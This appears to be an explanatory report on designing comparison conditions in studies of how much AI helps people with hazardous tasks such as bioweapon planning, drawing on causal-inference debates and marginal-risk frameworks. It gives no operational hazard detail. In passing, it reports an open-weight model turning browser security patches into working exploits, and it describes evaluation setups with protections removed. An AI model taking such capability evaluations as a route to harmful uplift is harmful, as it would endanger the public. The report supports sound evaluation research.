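# Feasible Comparison Conditions in Studies of How Much AI Helps with Hazardous Tasks

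## What an uplift study compares

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give the system to some participants (the assisted group) and something else, such as the ordinary internet, to the others (the comparison group), then compare how well the two groups perform the same task. The uplift is the change in performance that access to the system causes, relative to what the comparison group had. Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, the design used to test drugs. In studies of misuse, the task stands in for part of something dangerous, such as a step towards a biological weapon or an intrusion into a computer network, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what restrictions. The size of the uplift depends on what the comparison group is given. Several choices are defensible, but they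 lead to different numbers, and some are becoming hard to provide.

Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, collects the conflicting uses. RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has applied it to changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next. The word also suggests improvement, which a trial may not find. For comparing conditions, it is more useful to define uplift neutrally, as a change in people's performance that can be positive, zero or negative.

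### Why test people and not only the model

Developers want to measure uplift because their own safety rules depend on it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave participants up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and the other had Claude with its usual protections removed. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, participants with the Claude 4 models scored higher, and Anthropic then switched on a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3. The company said it did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education attempt such a weapon.

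The EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report theirs publicly, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a study based on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. The UK has also put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab. One of the lab's two purposes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, is to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Much of the concern is about novices. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on the idea that people without laboratory experience will fail. A trial can directly investigate whether AI makes inexperience less of a barrier.

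A cheaper approach is to test the model alone on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scored answers. An evaluator learns from a high score that the model can answer questions written by someone competent, but not what a novice would think to ask, whether the novice would spot a wrong answer, or whether a search engine would have worked just as well. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and his colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times, wrote in early 2026 that models were doing better and better on biology benchmarks, but that it remained unclear whether novices using them outperformed novices with only the internet.

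Watching people use a model can show why it helps less than it could. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. In the early runs, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based model that replaced it mostly avoided this, but its answers were so long that volunteers lost time sifting through them. A question-and-answer test would probably have missed both problems. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report frequent wrong advice in the transcripts of a larger laboratory trial. The user's experience with AI also matters. One of the experts whom Paskov and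 colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for a complete newcomer to AI, and possibly a good deal for the same person after six months of practice.

Benchmarks are still useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes trials in people as slow and expensive. In an earlier account of its methods, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it described using automated tests as a broad but shallow first check to help evaluators decide where to investigate further.

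### Two possible results, only one of them observed

A participant, $i$, either completes a task or does not. Her result is $Y_i(1)$ if she has the AI system and $Y_i(0)$ if she is in the comparison condition, and each equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. The effect of the AI system on her is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which nobody can observe because she attempts the task under only one condition.

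Having the same person do the task twice, once with the chatbot and once without, gives a valid comparison only under strong conditions. One of them, according to the standard textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), is that nothing carries over from the first attempt to the second. This condition fails when a person learns a procedure from the chatbot on her first attempt, because she cannot unlearn it before her second.

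Researchers therefore give up on the individual and estimate an average. They assign each participant by chance, which is the "randomised" in randomised controlled trial. Chance takes no account of skill, patience or previous experience, so the two groups differ in these respects only by accident, and in a large trial not by much. Had the coin fallen the other way for everybody, each condition would be expected to show the same success rate as before. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable. The success rate in the assisted group then estimates what the rate would have been had everyone been assisted, the rate in the comparison group does the same for the comparison condition, and the difference between them estimates the average effect:

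$$E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

Here $E$ is the average over the population of interest. For a result that is either 0 or 1, that average is the probability of success.

Suppose 30 of 100 participants with the AI system complete a task, and 20 of 100 participants without it do. The risk difference is $0.30 - 0.20 = 0.10$, or 10 percentage points, which means one additional success for every ten people who get the system. The risk ratio is $0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5$. "Risk" here means the chance of completing the task; the term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually death or disease.

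Whether to use the risk ratio or the risk difference depends on the question. Hernán and Robins give the example of an outcome that occurs in 3 people per million with a treatment and 1 per million without it, so the risk ratio is 3 and the risk difference is 0.000002. For a rare catastrophe, the ratio can sound alarming and the difference trivial, but neither is very informative without knowing how many people will try to cause one and how much harm a success would do.

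The invented result is also less certain than it looks. With 100 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the risk difference runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no uplift and with uplift twice as large as the estimate. Such uncertainty is common, since the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, about half as many as in the example.

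The average effect also does not show how many people the AI system helped, however large the sample. If the success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the system, the system may have turned 10 failures per hundred people into successes and caused no failures. It may equally have helped 20 per hundred succeed and caused 10 to fail who would have succeeded without it. Someone worried about misuse cares mostly about the people who succeeded only because of the system.

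### What has to hold for the subtraction to mean anything

Randomisation accounts for differences between people, but it does not guarantee that the two conditions are well defined or that participants don't affect one another's results.

Consistency is the assumption that each condition is specified precisely enough that a participant's observed result under it is the potential outcome the researchers had in mind. Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem with heart transplants. If a patient would survive with one surgeon and die with another, "his outcome with a transplant" has no single value unless the surgeon is specified. The same problem arises when a provider updates an AI system partway through a study. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study described a model that began to refuse more requests while its name stayed the same.

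The comparison side is at least as vulnerable, because "without AI" doesn't specify how a person came to be without it. Hernán and Robins make this point about body weight. A man who gains 20 kilograms by exercising less may have a fatal heart attack that he would have avoided if he had gained the same weight by eating more, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" is too vague to have a value. Similarly, a person can be without AI because a supervisor has blocked the chatbots, because she has only a shelf of textbooks, or because the year is 2019, and there is no reason to expect the same performance in each case. A study can't specify every detail of the condition and doesn't need to. The participants' choice of browser makes no difference, for example, but whether their search engine shows an AI-written answer above the links may well matter. People who know the task should judge which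 details matter.

Positivity means that every participant had some chance of ending up in either condition. A coin flip guarantees each participant a chance of *assignment* to either condition, but the researchers must also be able to deliver that condition. If no participant can in practice work for a month without using AI, then assigning half of them to "a month without AI" provides no information about such a month.

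The last assumption, no interference, is that one participant's assignment doesn't affect other participants' results. It fails when participants exchange information about the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that this may happen when they know each other or share a location. If an assisted participant passes on what she learned from the model, the comparison group improves and the measured uplift shrinks. Contamination, in which members of the comparison group break the rules by using AI themselves, usually lowers the estimate too, but it is a separate problem because it can happen among people who never meet.

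### The other condition is part of the number

Hernán and Robins call "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until someone states the contrast, such as a fixed daily dose over a stated period against no aspirin. "The uplift of model M" is incomplete in the same way. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of every 100 people who have model M complete a task, and that researchers also run three comparison groups.

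| What the comparison group has | Successes per 100 | Risk difference for M | Risk ratio for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet and an older AI model that anyone can download | 27 | 3 points | 1.11 |
| The internet without AI chatbots | 20 | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Only the tools and web pages that existed in 2019 | 15 | 15 points | 2.0 |

The model, the people and the 30 successes are the same in every row. A developer whose rule was to add protections once a model doubles the success rate would add them based on the last row, but would release the model unchanged based on either of the others. Each row is a valid answer to a different question: how much M adds to the tools already in circulation, how much it adds to a search engine, and how much M and everything else since 2019 have together improved people's success rate.

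Published descriptions of uplift studies differ in what they compare AI with. AISI refers to help beyond what people would get from the internet. The older AI Safety Institute text refers to "existing tools such as internet search", which readers today could take to include or exclude chatbots. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, some developers specify "2023 level online resources" to keep the influence of AI out of the comparison. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees gave the example that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so the measured benefit of Copilot depends on which earlier tool it is compared with.

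*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence for reporting uplift results. The researcher fills in the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the comparison condition, and the study period, then adds that any broader claim needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the data. Many headline statements about uplift omit the comparison condition.

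### Stand-in people and stand-in tasks

A misuse study uses substitutes for both the real attackers and the real task. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they recruit students, professionals or specialists. Paskov and colleagues note that these participants' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of a real adversary. A paid volunteer may give up on the second afternoon, when a committed attacker would continue for a year, but she may also be much more capable than the attacker she represents.

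The task has to be a substitute because nobody should make a weapon to find out whether novices can. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among the properties of a good laboratory task. It should involve no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake by a beginner should create any. They used a common, harmless exercise with bacteria that requires some of the same skills as dangerous work. Other studies require only a written plan, which is safer still, but Romero-Severson and colleagues stress the large gap between describing such a project and carrying it out, especially for people without expertise. Similarly, an interviewee who was designing a cyber study doubted whether the practice environment resembled real networks closely enough for the uplift measured there to matter.

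A harmless task has to stand in for a specific threat. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider uplift poorly defined until researchers specify the attacker, his goal and his resources. If the attacker is a lone amateur who wants to cause a disturbance, the right measure might be whether participants can finish the procedure at all with poor equipment. If he needs a certain quantity of a purified substance, the right measure would be the yield of a harmless equivalent. The description also affects the comparison condition, because it determines which tools the attacker would have without the model. Each task covers only one route to the attacker's goal, so finding no uplift on that route is weak evidence about the others.

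### Three levels of feasibility

A comparison condition is feasible if it can be produced, at least approximately. Depending on the claim, it may have to be produced for the participant, the attacker she represents, or the world at large. This report's three-way division does not come from the literature on uplift studies.

For an individual participant, a condition is feasible if researchers can assign it, meaning they can put her in it and keep her there until the task is over. For example, they can have her work for two days at a supervised computer with chatbots blocked. If she has used chatbots for years, they can't create a condition in which she has never learned anything from one, because blocking chatbots doesn't remove what she has already learned.

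A comparison condition is feasible at the level of the attacker if the person described in the threat model could have the tools it provides, and only those, at the time the claim is about. Some conditions that researchers can create fail this test. Paskov and colleagues report that some studies give the comparison group access to human experts. Researchers can arrange that easily enough, but a lone attacker without contacts cannot. The internet without chatbots is a less clear case. An attacker could avoid AI, so the condition is technically open to him, but he has little reason to choose it while capable models are free to download.

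At the level of the world, a condition is feasible if some decision or turn of events could have left everybody in it. A world with all of today's AI models except M is clearly feasible, because M's developer can bring it about by not releasing M. A world in 2026 with no capable AI anywhere is much less feasible, because it would require a different history going back years, and no developer or government can now bring it about. A trial can also be unable to create a world-level condition that is possible. Once M is on general release, the people an attacker asks for advice have access to it too, as do the people who write on the forums he reads, and an experiment on 200 participants cannot place half of them in a society without M.

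Researchers disagree about whether a comparison must be feasible for its result to be meaningful. Either way, it is useful to distinguish effects on participants, on attackers and on the world, because a trial produces data about participants, while people who cite those data are nearly always making decisions about attackers or the world.

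## Must the comparison condition be possible?

Epidemiologists have argued for years over whether obesity can have an effect on how long people live, because nobody can assign a person to be obese. Economic historians had a similar argument about what the United States would have been like without railroads. A "without AI" condition raises the same difficulty whenever nobody can now put a person or a society into it.

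Both arguments tend to involve a confusion between feasible conditions and well-defined ones. A condition is well defined if a given person has one outcome under it. Gaining 20 kilograms, the earlier example, is feasible but poorly defined. Conversely, Hernán and Robins point out that scientists considered the effect of a genetic variant on disease well defined enough to study before anybody had the technology to alter a gene.

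### The case for requiring it

The statistician Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), required every unit in a causal comparison to be potentially exposable to each of the causes being compared. In an uplift study the units are the participants, so it must be possible for each participant to end up in either condition, though she need not experience both. The associated slogan is "no causation without manipulation". The reasoning is that if a participant could never be in the comparison condition, it is unclear what would produce her potential outcome $Y_i(0)$.

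A volunteer who could have been assigned the computer with chatbots blocked passes this test for that condition. If she has used chatbots since school, she fails it for the condition "has never used a chatbot", though she would have passed as a small child. Whether a person is exposable to a condition therefore depends on the date being considered.

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected to studies that estimate how many deaths obesity causes. These studies compare people by body mass index without specifying how anyone's index would change, and different ways of changing it may lead to different mortality even if the same person ends up at the same index. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), who oppose this argument in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, illustrate it with made-up figures. Exercise might prevent 100,000 deaths a year among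 obese people, diet 50,000, both together 120,000, and liposuction none. On Hernán and Taubman's view, "the number of deaths due to obesity" then has no single value. Hernán and Robins argue that once researchers specify the method and the dates, they are estimating the effect of a diet or an exercise programme and no longer the effect of obesity.

The title question of Hernán (2016), *Does water kill?*, has the same defect. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, a set of slides for a Princeton reading group, fixes it step by step using the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Lundberg first asks whether fresh water kills, then whether a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump kills, and then whether that swig kills if someone drinks it between August 31 and September 10, compared with taking all of one's water from other pumps. The last version adds that nobody starts a rehydration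 treatment when the diarrhoea begins, a condition that affects who dies even though it has nothing to do with the water.

The question "Could this volunteer do the task without AI?" has to be handled the same way. Besides blocking chatbots and AI-written search answers, researchers would have to say whether she may phone a friend who has a chatbot. Such a call plays the same role here as the rehydration treatment does in the cholera question.

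The amount of detail needed depends on the outcome. Hernán and Robins give the example of obesity and job discrimination, where the outcome is whether an employer who has seen an applicant's photograph invites him to an interview. The employer reacts to how the applicant looks, so it may not matter how he came to be obese. Similarly, if the task is to follow printed instructions for an hour, the reason a participant has no AI probably makes little difference. But if she has to diagnose her own mistakes over several weeks, her past use of chatbots may matter a good deal.

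Another argument is practical. In a passage that Vandenbroucke and colleagues quote, Hernán questions the point of estimating an effect that is not well defined, since scientists cannot relate the number to a mechanism and policy makers cannot turn it into an intervention.

### Railroads and branching points

Robert Fogel, an economic historian, made the best-known attempt to estimate what would have happened under conditions that nobody could create. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), he asked how much smaller the American economy of 1890 would have been without railroads. He compared the costs of shipping goods by rail and by water and wagon, and considered canals that Americans might have built without trains. He concluded that the loss would have been no more than a few per cent of national output, far less than one would expect from the railroads' reputation.

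Jon Elster, a social theorist, replied in *Logic and Society* (1978) that one cannot just assume an 1890 without railroads. One has to find an earlier branching point, a moment when history could have gone differently, and show that an 1890 without railroads could have followed. The choice of moment affects the answer. If every railroad had vanished in 1889, farms and cities would have been in places that made sense only with trains, whereas if railroads had never been built, people would have had decades to settle elsewhere and improve other kinds of transport.

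Filling in those decades requires a theory, and Elster saw a problem with this. Fogel had suggested that motor vehicles might have arrived sooner in a world without trains. Supporting that suggestion takes a theory of how inventions come about, but a theory good enough to do so might also imply that somebody was bound to invent the railroad. A weaker theory would let one assume a world without railroads but wouldn't support much of a conclusion about what would have followed.

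Writers on historical counterfactuals also have a rule of thumb for choosing the branching point: rewrite as little of the past as possible, because each additional change has consequences that have to be guessed. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin include a version of this rule among their criteria in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The rule is in tension with Elster's demand, because a late branching point changes less of the past but may require a nearly impossible event, while an early one is more plausible but leaves more to guess.

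A 2026 without AI has the same problem, because "the world without AI" could mean different worlds. In the one that diverges latest from our own, every provider switches its models off one morning. This changes little of the past, but people still have the copies they downloaded, the text that models wrote on the web, and what they learned from chatbots. In a world that diverges earlier, language models never become useful, and search engines, forums, teaching and laboratory software have several years to develop differently. There is no reason to think an attacker would do equally well in both worlds. By contrast, a world without one particular unreleased model depends on a decision that its developer has yet to make, so describing it doesn't require changing the past.

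### Two ways to take the AI away

Causal models make the difference between these kinds of counterfactual exact. Let $U$ stand for the background conditions, meaning everything about the person and her world that the model takes as given. Let $A$ be 1 if she has AI and 0 if she doesn't, and let $Y$ be her result. The model consists of two equations:

$$A = f_A(U), \qquad Y = f_Y(A, U)$$

Suppose the actual background is $u$, and she has AI under $u$. An intervention replaces the equation for $A$ with $A = 0$ and keeps $u$ the same, so her result is $f_Y(0, u)$. A backtracking counterfactual keeps both equations and changes the background to some $u'$ under which she would not have had AI, so that $f_A(u') = 0$. Her result is then $f_Y(0, u')$. Many backgrounds may satisfy that condition, and each may give a different result.

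The invented figures from the previous section can illustrate this: 30 successes per 100 people with model M, 20 with the internet but no chatbots, and 15 with only what existed in 2019. Let $W$ be 1 if a person has the better web pages and other tools that have appeared since 2019, and 0 if she doesn't. Then this equation reproduces the successes per 100 people:

$$Y = 15 + 5W + 10A$$

Suppose that the same wave of technical progress, which belongs to the background $U$, produced both the AI and the better tools. An intervention that blocks the AI sets $A$ to 0 and leaves $W$ at 1, which gives 20 successes and an effect of 10 points. Backtracking to a world without that progress sets both to 0, which gives 15 successes and an effect of 15 points. In another possible history, no one develops chatbots, people keep answering one another's questions on forums, and 22 of every 100 succeed, so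 the effect of AI is 8 points. Anyone who backtracks therefore has to choose a history before reporting an effect.

A disagreement about the weather shows how easily the two readings get confused. VanderWeele (2018), in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, considers what would have happened if a town's temperature had been 30 degrees instead of 40. The wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns might all have had to be different too, and different combinations could have very different consequences. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers that one should hold all of these at their current values and change only the temperature. Pearl is describing an intervention, whereas VanderWeele's difficulty arises from backtracking, which asks what else would have had to change. Elster's demand for a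 branching point also requires backtracking, and the minimal-rewriting rule limits how far back to go.

### The case against requiring it

Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, thinks Hernán and Taubman confuse a cause with the tools for changing it. He writes $do(\text{obesity} = x)$ for the smallest imaginable change that would set a person's obesity to $x$ while leaving everything else intact, including the way her body responds. The effect of that change on mortality depends on the level $x$ and on her biology, but not on diet or exercise, because neither is part of the definition.

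Pearl's analogy is the air pressure in a tyre, which nobody can change without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas. Each of these changes has side effects, but people still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the ride. Pearl argues that by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and it would be hard to explain why doctors measure it.

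He also argues that such effects can inform judgements about many policies. No available law or educational campaign can stop people from smoking, but a government can ban cigarette advertising. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because that effect is a stable biological fact that carries over from one country to another. If smoking had no effect on cancer, one could conclude that higher cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer, without studying the taxes.

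Vandenbroucke and colleagues criticize the requirement that a comparison condition be feasible. Moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes, and heat waves cause deaths, although nobody can currently prevent plate movement or heat waves. What people can do also changes over time. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before they had statins to lower it, and medicine could hardly have learned to treat more causes if researchers had refused to study those they could not yet treat. Vandenbroucke and colleagues think the mistake is to confuse specifying a condition with being able to carry it out.

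They also doubt that anyone can meet the demand for well-specified interventions. Hernán and Taubman treat an hour of strenuous exercise a day as well specified, but running and boxing may affect mortality differently. Before asking about running, one would have to know whether sprinting differs from middle-distance running, and before that whether 100 metres differs from 200. In other cases the details hardly matter, as with drugs that lower blood pressure by different mechanisms but benefit patients in much the same way. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in an *Authors’ Reply* to VanderWeele and other critics, add that if researchers may imagine changing only a person's exercise habits, it is unclear why they may not imagine changing only her obesity.

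The two sides disagree less than these exchanges suggest. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, defend the approach that Vandenbroucke and colleagues attack, and they call the distinction between specifying and doing uncontentious. They deny that most people in their field ever required interventions to be humanly feasible, except in research meant to guide imminent policy decisions. Broadbent and colleagues welcomed a similar clarification from VanderWeele but complained that the field's worked examples nearly always involve something people can do. Few of these writers, then, would insist that a comparison is meaningless just because it is infeasible.

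Pearl's argument is convincing for tyre pressure, but "without AI" seems different. Pressure is a single quantity, and a model can show what responds to it, whereas there are many ways to be without AI. The phrase is more like another of Pearl's examples, the instruction to exercise for at least half an hour each day, which he treats as a choice among several actions. He accepts that, without further assumptions, such an instruction gives a range of values. Lundberg, presenting Pearl's side for the sake of discussion, says that an effect is vague only if the causal diagram is too imprecise and therefore wrong. But whoever draws the diagram still has to supply the detail that Hernán would ask for in the description of the intervention.

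### Requiring a single outcome

VanderWeele takes a middle position. He calls a hypothetical condition well defined for a given outcome and population if, for each person, the condition, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together fix a single outcome or a single probability distribution over outcomes. Human action is not necessary for this, since one can imagine a single genetic variant being different while the rest of the universe stays the same. It is also not sufficient, because "take pill A" is still ambiguous for a patient who reacts differently in the morning and the evening. In his view, whether anybody could carry out the change matters more for whether the answer is useful for policy than for whether the question makes sense.

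His definition also explains why coarse outcomes are easier to work with. A condition may not determine a patient's exact blood pressure but may still determine whether it is above 130. Similarly, a participant may finish a task at different times under two versions of "no chatbots" but still finish it under both.

If a condition remains somewhat ambiguous, the estimate may still be interpretable using theory that VanderWeele and Hernán (2013) helped develop in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*. Under certain assumptions, the estimated effect of an ambiguous condition is an average over its versions, weighted by how often each occurs. As an invented example, suppose an internet-only group has 100 people. Of the 60 who have used chatbots for years, 15 succeed, and of the 40 who never have, 5 succeed. The overall rate of 20 per 100 is sound for that mixture of people but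 does not apply to a group with a different mixture. If nobody asked the participants about their past chatbot use, the mixture is unknown.

The positions give the following answers for one person and for the world.

| Requirement | "This person without AI" | "The world without AI" |
|---|---|---|
| The unit must be potentially exposable | Met if she could have landed in the group without it; not met for "has never used AI" once she has | Not met in 2026 |
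| The intervention must be well defined | Met once researchers specify how, and for how long, she goes without | Not met until somebody names the event that removes AI |
| There must be a branching point | Met on the day of assignment | Needs a date at which AI could have failed to arrive, and a history from then on |
| A causal model must define the change | Set her access to 0 and leave her skills and other tools as they are | Needs a model of everything that AI has changed |
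| The condition must fix one outcome | Often met for a coarse outcome, such as finishing or not | Many different worlds fit the words |

The choice of comparison condition (column) matters more than the choice of requirement (row). All five requirements can be met for a participant who works without a chatbot for two days, even though their proponents disagree about obesity. For the world without AI, potential exposability can't be met, and the other four can be met only if someone describes that world in much more detail.

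### What replaces the experiment

Suppose somebody does add the detail, and describes a 2026 without AI precisely enough for an attacker in it to have a definite chance of success. The claim is then meaningful, but no trial can check it. Hernán and Robins describe a small version of this problem. Researchers want to know the effect of a heart transplant by a surgeon who has done at least ten transplants in the past five years, but every surgeon in their data has done between five and nine. The question is clear, but the researchers can answer it only by assuming that the two kinds of surgeon get the same results. That may be reasonable if surgeons learn little after their fifth transplant, but it would be hard to defend if every surgeon in the data had done just one.

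An uplift study faces a similar gap if the claim is about people who have never used AI and the only available participants are experienced users with their chatbots blocked. These participants may do better than people who have never used AI, because they remember what they learned from chatbots, or worse, because they have lost the habit of searching and reading for themselves. Suppose 20% of them succeed, and experts think past use could have moved the rate by up to 5 percentage points in either direction. The rate for people who have never used AI would then be between 15% and 25%. If 30% succeed with model M, the effect of M relative to people who have never used AI would be between 5 and 15 percentage points.

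A larger trial with 10,000 people in each group would shrink the 95% confidence interval for the measured difference to about 1.2 points on either side of 10. But it would hardly narrow the range from 5 to 15, because that range comes from the experts' judgement about people whom nobody tested.

Epidemiologists sometimes accept this kind of dependence on assumptions. Daniel and colleagues describe research on how many intensive-care patients would have died if all of them had avoided hospital infections, although no feasible measure prevents every infection. They also defend certain estimates of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, although no randomised experiment could check these estimates even in principle. They consider the questions important enough to justify the assumptions and recommend testing how much the answers change under different assumptions.

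Other kinds of evidence can partly make up for a missing experiment. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that the same genetic makeup might incline people to both. A decisive test would have required assigning young people to smoke for decades. Vandenbroucke and colleagues recount that scientists in the 1950s rejected Fisher's idea largely because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, as smoking spread, and no genetic variant could have spread so quickly. Trends over time are generally weak evidence, but this one was strong evidence against Fisher's explanation.

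The same approach would have more trouble with AI. If novices became better at a laboratory task over the years in which chatbots spread, better instructional videos and cheaper equipment over the same period might explain the improvement just as well. Even a convincing argument of this kind would mostly establish that AI made some difference. Daniel and colleagues point out that claiming an effect has a particular size takes more assumptions than claiming that something is a cause. A safety rule that takes effect when a model doubles the success rate can't be applied without an estimate of that size.

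Their exception for imminent policy decisions applies to most misuse studies, because the developer must decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. None of these choices leads to a 2026 in which AI was never developed. An estimate relative to that world can still show how much the overall danger has grown, which matters to a developer whose policy uses a past year as its reference point, but it can't show how much danger withholding this model would avert.

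## Comparing with what an attacker could use today

The main argument for a present-day baseline is that when a developer withholds a model, attackers use their next-best option, which is now often another AI model. Withholding the model leaves attackers' other tools roughly as they were. The harm it would prevent is therefore the difference between what attackers would achieve with the model and what they would achieve with the best tool they have left.

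In the invented figures used earlier, M adds 10 successes per 100 people compared with the internet alone, but only 3 compared with an older model that anyone can download. If everyone switched to the older model, withholding M would prevent only 3 successes per 100 people. Unlike a world without AI, this comparison condition is feasible, because researchers can give participants the older model, attackers can already download it, and developers can withhold M.

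### Marginal risk

The best-known version of this approach comes from the debate over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or existing technologies such as web search. They introduced the idea partly because researchers were reaching opposite conclusions from the same facts. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but much of that information is already on the internet.

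Their framework has six steps, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. The first is to identify the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources. The second is to describe the risk that exists without open models, and the third is to describe the defences already in place. The fourth is to set out the evidence that open models add to that risk. The fifth is to consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and the sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. An uplift study provides evidence only for the fourth step. Even a large uplift may add little risk if existing defences would stop the attack.

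Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. The marginal risk was considerable, in their judgment, for sexual images made of real people without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and victims had already suffered harm.

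A marginal-risk judgement applies to a particular date, and the low rating for vulnerability searches is from early 2024. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, included a report that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. This shows that both the new models and the alternatives to them can change a great deal in two years. It doesn't show that the open model's marginal risk was high, since closed models might do the same job.

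The choice of alternative also depends on which options the developer is considering. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one can compare open release with a more restricted release of the same model. A company that already sells access to M and is thinking of publishing its weights should ask what attackers would gain from the weights that they couldn't get from the version on sale. That depends on how well that version's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

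They accept that marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Their framework doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day doesn't rule out later harm, because other people can modify an open-weight model and weaken its protections further. It recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a new evaluation. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

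### How developers' policies use the comparison

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, has a section titled "Marginal risk". When OpenAI announced the current version in 2025, it wrote that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

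The condition about overall risk is a marginal-risk test. If a rival's system already gives attackers the same help, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards may add little risk. The promise to remain more protective goes further than this test requires, because a developer that cared only about the risk it added could match its rival's safeguards.

Anthropic made a broader change in 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that the overall level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". Its previous policy had committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

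The new policy keeps some assessment of absolute risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing both overall and marginal risk. Reporting both partly answers the objection that a baseline that moves with each release can hide accumulated risk.

None of these commitments specifies what researchers should give a comparison group. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act include legal duties to evaluate a model or publish the results, but such duties do not determine the comparison either, unless the law or an accompanying code names one.

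### Estimating the effect of substitution

Withholding a model helps only until attackers can get something equally good. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how many additional successes a release would cause before then:

$$\text{extra successes} = a \times (p_M - p_B) \times T$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per month, $p_M$ is the success rate with the new model, $p_B$ is the success rate with the best alternative, and $T$ is the number of months until an equal alternative exists.

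Suppose attackers make one attempt a month, succeed 5% of the time with M and 2% of the time with an older model, and will have an equally good alternative to M in four months. Releasing M then causes $1 \times (0.05 - 0.02) \times 4 = 0.12$ extra successes on average, or about one for every eight such releases. If an equally good model is already available, releasing M causes no extra successes, however dangerous M is.

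An uplift trial can estimate at most the difference $p_M - p_B$, and only for a substitute task. The number of attempts has to come from other sources, such as intelligence work or historical records, and the time until an equal alternative is available from research on how quickly other models catch up. The result is also sensitive to assumptions that the formula leaves out.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Extra successes |
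|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 × (0.05 − 0.02) × 4 | 0.12 |
| Attackers would otherwise use only a search engine, and succeed 1% of the time | 1 × (0.05 − 0.01) × 4 | 0.16 |
| The alternatives improve steadily from 2% to 5% over the four months | 1 × 0.015 × 4 | 0.06 |
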